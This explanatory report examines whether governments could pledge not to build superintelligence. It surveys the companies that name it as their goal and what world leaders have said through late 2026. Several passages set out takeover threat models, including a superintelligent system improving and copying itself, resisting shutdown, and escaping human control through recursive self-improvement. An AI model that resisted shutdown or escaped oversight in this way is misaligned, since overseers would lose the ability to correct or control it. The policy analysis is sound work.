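# National pledges not to build superintelligence and the companies trying to build it

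## What a national pledge on superintelligence would promise

In a national pledge on superintelligence, a government publicly promises, on its own and without a treaty, that there will be no superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, programming, planning, persuasion and scientific research. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system yet, and scientists, campaigners and some legislators want governments to make the pledge before anybody does.

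The most capable AI systems, however, come mostly from private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, known as frontier companies. Several of them name superintelligence as their goal. A government that promises superintelligence will not be built is therefore mostly making a promise about what these companies will do.

### Superintelligence and today's models

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automated training process, not engineers, sets the weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case for a halt on this opacity. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research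 Institute, a nonprofit that wants all countries to stop.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the newest frontier models in November 2026. Their abilities are very uneven. About a week later, in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) described Alpöge's claim as unverified. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same issue he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. A superintelligence would have few or no such weak subjects and would be far more capable than the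 best people.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, lies between the two. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. They expect it to come before superintelligence, and they worry about it mainly because it could do AI research. AI systems that build better AI systems, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement, might go from human level to far beyond it in months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

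Nobody knows how close superintelligence is. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by AI company employees, that the companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there is no such risk and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year. These are opinions rather than measurements. Schulman and Wang know the systems from inside but work in the industry that sells them, and Prescod-Weinstein's post denied the risk without giving an argument.

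People who want the pledge fear losing control of superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares it with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown, none of which a warhead can do. Supporters of the technology expect it to cure diseases, help with climate change and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Many who want a prohibition want these benefits too, but think narrower, controllable AI tools can deliver them.

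Definitions of superintelligence vary, which matters to anyone drafting a pledge not to build it. The preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a prohibition, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". A model that proves great theorems but writes dull prose might meet only the press release's definition. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes autonomous systems "which no human can control" (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, 2026). If a law used his wording, a company could argue that its system is exempt because its engineers control it. The bills in London and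 Washington have their own statutory definitions.

In American politics, "super intelligence" can also mean AI in general. Six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (2026) warned that the accord uses the term this way because President Trump prefers it as a name for the technology. A White House promise about "super intelligence" could therefore be about chatbots.

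### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day. It is a single sentence of about thirty words. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until both scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour.

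The scientific condition requires scientists to agree that development *will* be safe, which is a forecast about how actual developers will behave. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires only a consensus that it *can* be done safely. That is easier to satisfy, since a laboratory demonstration might be enough even if half the industry ignored the method. Browne, who signed the Statement, also paraphrases it with "can". A government might adopt either wording without noticing the difference.

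The signatories are unusually varied. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list also includes five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

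It is unclear how many people have signed. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 that autumn. The Statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. But the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026, a number that had not changed since at least February. The two totals cannot both be counts of the same thing. The lower one is the more cautious figure to cite because it comes from the Statement's own site. Neither is much evidence of expert opinion, since anyone can sign.

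The Institute published a US poll alongside the Statement. According to the press release, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, cited the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who did not pick the status quo may have had no opinion, or may have wanted both modest rules and a race. The relevant figure is the 64%, though it comes from a campaigning organisation's own poll.

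The Statement contains no request for a national pledge. It names no government and does not specify who should impose the prohibition, on whom, or in which countries. Its preamble gives a more modest aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Russell described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits poorly with the word "prohibition", but he is right that the prohibition is conditional.

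Other open letters have had clearer addressees. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, in a letter with 31,810 signatories according to its *FLI Open Letters*. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from 1,386 employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask for a prohibition. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) sensibly points out that support for one of these demands should not count as support for the other. Anybody who wants a government to make a pledge on superintelligence has to write it from scratch, starting with whose conduct it covers.

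### Three promises a government could make

A government could promise any of the following, and a newspaper might report each of them as a pledge not to build superintelligence:

1. An agency pledge: the government's own bodies, such as its armed forces, intelligence services and national laboratories, will not build superintelligence.
2. A territorial pledge: nobody in the country will build it, companies included.
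3. A global pledge: the government will work to stop anybody from building it anywhere.

An agency pledge is the easiest to keep, since ministers can keep it by giving orders to their own staff. But it does almost nothing where the builders are private. Suppose that a US president promises that no federal agency will build superintelligence. OpenAI is a private company in San Francisco, and on 30 November 2026 its leaders wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If OpenAI finished a superintelligent system two years later in a privately owned data centre, the United States would have a superintelligence even though the president had kept the promise, because no federal employee would have built it.

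The example is hypothetical. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the post's co-authors according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They may mean it, but under an agency pledge the decision would remain theirs, and every other company would make its own.

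A territorial pledge closes that gap on paper. Browne argues that the UK should begin by prohibiting development "on British soil". The government would then be making a promise about people who do not work for it, so it would need some legal power to stop them. Browne notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI models, evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis. A company with its headquarters in London could also train a model on rented computers abroad, and whether that counted as building superintelligence in Britain would depend on the pledge's wording.

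Even a pledge that fully stopped development within one country might delay superintelligence only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restricting anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about the time needed to reach today's frontier, and the researchers say it is unclear how far that frontier is from superintelligence. If the estimates are roughly right, a national ban would delay superintelligence but not prevent it, which is why Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that enforces a worldwide halt.

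Campaigners disagree about the order of steps. Browne wants Britain to ban development first and then build a coalition of states. Miotti holds that a US ban must come with an international policy to "prevent and deter" development elsewhere, and he describes the British bill of 8 September 2026 as combining a domestic ban with a duty to champion an international agreement. A government that still allows development at home is poorly placed to ask others to forbid it, which is an argument for going first. But a country that goes first stops its own companies while foreign rivals carry on.

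A global pledge sounds the most ambitious but is the hardest to hold a government to, because it promises only effort. A government can keep it without achieving anything, and unless the wording sets out what the effort must include, raising the matter at one summit would be enough. A global pledge alone would not even oblige the government to stop companies at home from building superintelligence. A useful pledge would probably combine the territorial and global promises, with the agency promise following almost automatically, since government laboratories are in the territory too.

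Any pledge that lasts "until it can be controlled" also needs somebody to judge when that moment has come.

A government considering such a promise faces two questions. The first is whether others have reason to believe it while no rules bind the companies. Heads of state took a step towards addressing this in September 2026, when, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), they recognised "for the first time" that companies alone cannot manage the risks of AI. The second is who shapes the wording, since the companies have views on it and the means to press them. Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A government that borrowed that phrase would be promising to keep superintelligence within limits, and it could keep that promise even after somebody had built one.

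## The companies that name superintelligence as their goal

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, but Altman has called their company, OpenAI, a "superintelligence research company" since June 2025. Meta has a division named after superintelligence, Microsoft has a team named after it, and one start-up is called Safe Superintelligence. Other companies do much the same research under other names.

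### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and started work the following month, according to OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). It began as a nonprofit research organisation, and superintelligence was not its declared aim at first. Its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, is about AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a system could beat ordinary workers at most paid jobs without coming near the best scientists.

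The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

In May 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building the technology. The company expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, and it thought trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. The post also called for strong public oversight and said people around the world should decide democratically on the technology's limits.

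In December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" from there to superintelligence, according to TIME. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company" and wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He described the use of AI tools to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He suggested first solving alignment, meaning a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say what OpenAI should do if it failed to solve alignment.

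By April 2026 OpenAI's official wording had moved back from superintelligence to AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superintelligence appears once, in a warning about a "small handful of companies" controlling it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new text with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. The new principles do omit the Charter's promise to do so. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still included it in June 2026, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had withdrawn the promise. Altman did write that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

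OpenAI's most concrete goal is to automate AI research, and it states this goal without using the word superintelligence. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set a target of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The second system would handle whole research projects. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making "strong progress" towards the second, which it now dates to March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, though OpenAI says it would work under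 human supervision.

Fortune also reported that, by OpenAI's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. The ratio measures effort, and an agent can spend a day on something useless, so it does not show that AI already does three-quarters of the research. OpenAI also defined what counts as an intern, did the measuring and announced the result.

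On 30 November 2026 Altman endorsed limits on superintelligence, though he said this was "not a natural position" for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The next day he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027. The two positions are technically compatible, because a limit set above the next model would not delay its release, and OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

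Few audited numbers exist for OpenAI. Desmarais reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had a valuation of $800 billion, on par with OpenAI's. Such valuations are unaudited and based on what private investors agree to pay for shares. In the April principles, Altman conceded that OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and justified this by a belief in future prosperity.

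### Meta

Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang at the centre of its AI push (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and leads its Superintelligence Labs.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, usually calls the goal "personal superintelligence". He told investors in January 2026 that "this is going to be a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". In a July 2025 essay, he used the phrase to mean an AI that each person directs towards their own goals. That describes a consumer product and leaves open whether it would outperform the best humans at nearly everything, so Zuckerberg could meet his goal for 2026 with a very good assistant.

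In October, Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure. It had raised the lower figure at each quarterly report, from $115 billion in January. This forecast to investors covers the whole company, including the computers that rank posts and sell advertisements. Only part of the money, of unknown size, pays for research towards superintelligence.

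### Wang's essay of 22 November 2026

Wang posted his essay on X on a Sunday, just after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. The essay is unusual because Wang runs one of the largest superintelligence efforts and doubts that people could control the result.

Wang began with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he wrote may be the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised. He wrote that people had now solved it with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb, and he wrote that many physicists would consider the bomb a "homework problem" by comparison.

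Wang then turned to December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to ace the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, gives this part of the argument at length. Wang argued that the hardest contest problems take more raw intellect than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. Yet o3 could not do those people's jobs because it lacked field-specific knowledge, context and practical skill, which developers spent the next two years supplying. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said that, as a result, coding is nearly solved, cyber capabilities are extremely powerful, and models have become useful general-purpose aides.

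Wang expects the same thing to happen again at a higher level. He reasoned that a model that can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis is intelligent enough for any field. The remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and he expects AI to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field once developers fill them. Because AI research is less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, he thinks models will be able to automate all of it and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". They would also speed up research in biology, weapons and economics, perhaps until it moves too fast for people to understand or monitor.

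The premise about the proof has held up so far. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Lichtenberg adds that the million-dollar prize stays unclaimed until mathematicians have read the proof.

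The step from mathematics to everything else is weaker. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can find its mistakes and try again. Most of biology and economics has no such check. Wang's list of remaining gaps also includes experimentation, which is a large part of AI research. Experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. His conclusion about where AI is heading may still be right, but the essay gives little reason to think the last gaps will close quickly.

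Wang found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could maintain control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". These statements don't cover self-improvement under some constraint, or a system that is, say, twice as capable as the best people. It is also unclear what "1000x smarter" would mean, because nobody has a scale for measuring it. A company could agree with the whole essay and still build a superintelligence by most definitions.

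Wang criticized the attitude within his own industry that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only open question, calling it "lazy thinking". He thought people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI at all. He believed a better future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to depart from the "default path".

Wang did not say what the industry should do instead, and the Free Press Journal noted that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made the same criticism more sharply in a post that Common Dreams quoted, saying that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or stop, or that government should step in. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated a deal with China.

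According to Lichtenberg, the essay had more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, thought elected officials should do everything they could to stop the laboratories. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Wang answered the next day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that leaders of other laboratories had said much of this before, and that his point was that "this path is not inevitable".

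He then cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model, its help in leading the voluntary White House accord, and Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to use the "vast majority" of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Of these, only the delay was in itself a sacrifice for Meta, and it was temporary. The call on computing power would still allow a lot of spending on self-improvement. If Meta kept a tenth of this year's capital budget for AI that improves AI, that would be at least $13.5 billion, nearly as much as it paid for its share of Scale.

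Wang's doubts are still worth taking seriously as testimony, because he knows the systems and his essay gave critics of his employer plenty to quote. However, a warning that AI will soon outperform everyone also promotes AI.

### Microsoft, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba

Microsoft announced its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman said the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities that work "in service of" people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Microsoft also signalled that it wanted to be more self-sufficient in AI research and hardware and would invest more in chips and hiring.

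Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. On the day of Wang's essay, Musk posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported. The day before, he had credited the Riemann proof to "super intelligence". The proof came from Claude, made by xAI's competitor Anthropic, so Musk was not claiming that xAI had built superintelligence first. The two-word form is ambiguous, though "unequivocal" suggests he meant more than AI in general. If he was right, a pledge not to build superintelligence would come too late.

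Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement named a safe superintelligence as the company's only goal and only product, and they intended to sell nothing before it. The company raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. In April 2025 press reports put its valuation at $32 billion. Both sums are unaudited.

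In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had announced earlier that year that it planned to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That budget covers far more than research on superintelligence. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, names AGI as its goal instead.

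### The same goal under other names

Anthropic and Google DeepMind build systems as capable as those of the companies above, but neither has made superintelligence its slogan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October 2024 essay that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could run as millions of copies, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By the definition used here, that is superintelligence or very close to it. Google DeepMind describes its aim as AGI.

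Outlook Business counted Anthropic among the firms that had adopted "similar language" to Microsoft's, citing an internal Anthropic group working on ways to control AI before problems arise. A company might do this kind of safety research whether or not it was trying to build superintelligence.

The Riemann proof also makes it harder to sort companies by their slogans. It came from Anthropic, but Wang, who runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, took it as the clearest sign yet that superintelligence is close.

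### What a stated goal proves

A stated goal is reasonable evidence of intent. Altman, Zuckerberg and Wu told investors, customers or the public what they were trying to build, and they committed large sums to it. OpenAI has given a target month for its automated researcher, so a government can hardly claim later that it had no warning. Such statements also give regulators a reason to ask how the work is going.

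A company's description of its goal is weak evidence of what it is doing, because the description is easy to change. OpenAI changed its stated goal from AGI to superintelligence and partly back between 2018 and 2026, while its models kept getting more capable. The programmer Simon Willison compared its mission statements year by year and found smaller edits too. In 2018 the company dropped a passage about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly, in 2020 it shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity", and in 2021 it first mentioned general-purpose AI. An outsider could not have learned from these edits what OpenAI was about to train.

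Companies have also fought over the AGI label when money depended on it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a term that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. The Charter's definition was evidently too loose for that purpose. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* describes a second definition, shared by the two companies, of AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition depends on profit rather than ability, so a very capable system that earned nothing would not count as AGI. Willison noted that the contract term appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his new principles.

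Two partners could not rely on a mission statement to define AGI, and a company facing a legal prohibition would be even less willing to let the government define superintelligence. If a law forbade companies "whose purpose is to develop superintelligence" from training large models, it would apply to Safe Superintelligence Inc. because of its name, even when the company had ten employees. Meta would probably argue that personal superintelligence is an assistant, and Microsoft might rename its team. Anthropic has one of the strongest models in the world, but it could point out that it has never claimed this purpose. OpenAI could cite its Charter, which does not contain the word "superintelligence".

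A law that made companies liable for naming superintelligence as their goal would also lead them to say less. Wang's essay, OpenAI's date for its automated researcher and Altman's description of OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company" are useful to the public because companies and their executives can publish such statements freely. Under such a law, lawyers would remove the goal from company documents, and governments would lose some of their best evidence of companies' aims while the research continued.

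A rule would have to use a measure that doesn't depend on what a company calls its goal, such as the computing power it uses for training or how much of its research its own models carry out. OpenAI already publishes a version of the second measure, a count of agent-workdays. OpenAI does the counting itself and other laboratories may count differently, but a regulator could define a common measure and check it. The rule would then cover a company working towards an automated AI researcher whether it called the result "superintelligence", "powerful AI" or an "intern".

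## What governments have said so far

Several companies name superintelligence as their goal, but as of early December 2026 no government is known to have promised that it will not be built. A small state may have made such a promise without the international press noticing. Of the three governments that matter most, the United States refuses to slow development, the United Kingdom has declined to support a ban, and China has made no public commitment either way.

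Many governments have said that AI must stay under human control, but such a statement is not a pledge against building superintelligence.

### The call by 22 leaders

The nearest thing to a pledge came on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened in New York. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, joined other leaders in launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its central principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A superintelligence that nobody could control would breach that principle, but the leaders did not mention superintelligence or say what should happen to a company whose system breaches it.

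They made three requests instead:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

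The first request is odd because a company cannot make testing a legal requirement for itself. Legislatures can, and most of the signatories lead governments that could propose the law. The third request asks states to meet after a system has crossed a threshold, without committing to what they would do next. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and does not specify the thresholds.

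The leaders wrote that "industry, governments and society must act now". Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, generously read the call as an admission that companies alone cannot manage the risks.

Aguirre (2026) counts 22 countries behind the call in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the same institute. The correct figure is 22 leaders from 20 countries, as given in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). There are two fewer countries than leaders because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Mark Carney signed for Canada and Friedrich Merz for Germany. Canada, Germany and the EU are not known to have gone further towards a pledge, although the EU regulates large models through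 its AI Act.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at launch, according to Hindustan Times, though other leaders could still join. France's absence is a little surprising, since Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly the same week. None of the 20 countries is home to the companies described in the previous section, so the signatories were mostly asking for controls on other countries' firms. Their concern can still be sincere, because a loss of control would affect them too. Aguirre wants every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, and even countries without an AI industry could put pressure on those firms this way.

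Støre said he was responding to concerns that AI company representatives had expressed, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticized the plan in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a Swiss news agency report. He argues that governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that the companies would carry on during the years it takes to negotiate an agreement. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

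Spielkamp is probably right that this would be faster, but it would not ban superintelligence. A hacking law would not apply to a company that built superintelligence without breaking into anyone's computers.

UN officials have gone further than the leaders. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the secretary-general, listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats on 16 September. In his farewell address the following week, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. According to Brakel, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. His proposal is closer to a pledge than anything in the leaders' call, because it would restrict development and set a condition for lifting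 the restriction. But Türk cannot bind member states, and none has said publicly that it will act on his proposal.

### The American refusal

In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump did not, and he pushed back against calls for safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). The same month, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). A few days later,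 at the UN, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Trump's tone changed after the midterm elections, in which his party lost the House and the Senate. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November (setting from CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, but he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had no guardrails. China does regulate AI, though its 2023 rules for public generative AI services mostly concern content and registration. It would have been more accurate to say that China sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

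Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* gives a fuller account of the exchange. Douthat pointed out that some of the industry's leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Trump answered that the danger was less real than people say and that the Justice Department could manage it. He also said he had told the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare to go to prison.

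Fear of prison can make executives careful, which is a real argument against new rules. But the argument works badly for superintelligence, because prosecutors act after a crime, and the harm that supporters of a pledge fear might leave no prosecutors.

Trump spoke about AI again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, held on 18 and 19 November. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

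Between September and November, Trump went from denying the danger to conceding that somebody should keep an eye on it, but he has not named any guardrail he would accept. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a news report on the interview, concludes that it remains unclear how far his openness goes. Lautier is more critical. He points out that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws in court, and concludes that Trump objects to every guardrail that has actually been written.

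### The order renaming AI

On 29 September, the day he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, Trump signed an executive order changing the government's name for AI. Federal departments and agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, on websites and in reports, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The stated reason is that AI's growing capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump had earlier said that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake".

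The US government now uses the term "super intelligence" even for spam filters. If the White House announced next year that the United States would never allow super intelligence to escape human control, campaigners would read that as a promise about systems that outperform every scientist alive, but an official could claim to have kept it by pointing to a new rule on chatbots in federal offices.

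The new vocabulary makes Trump's promises vague, but his refusals are still clear. When he opposes any rule that would "control or stifle" super intelligence, he is rejecting limits on all AI, including superintelligence in the strict sense.

Journalists already have to explain what the term means. VOA told its readers that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". Common Dreams explained that Alexandr Wang's essay on superintelligence was not about Trump's word for AI. TechSpot reports that Musk and Zuckerberg have started using the president's term, so it is now also unclear whether some executives mean superintelligence or AI in general.

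The order applies to federal agencies, so Congress and foreign governments can still define "artificial superintelligence" in their own bills. An American official drafting a pledge would have to spell out the capabilities it covers, because the name alone no longer identifies them.

### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments would discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting due by November, and would open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use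 Trump's name for the technology.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the contents of the dialogue on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing the most capable models before release, and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that is safest to rely on only for Bessent's own words. Sputnik's editors added "superintelligence" in brackets where Bessent said "SI", which could give the impression that the two powers were negotiating about superintelligence. He described ordinary safety testing. Exchanging best practices obliges neither government to adopt them, and neither has said that the dialogue will consider slowing development.

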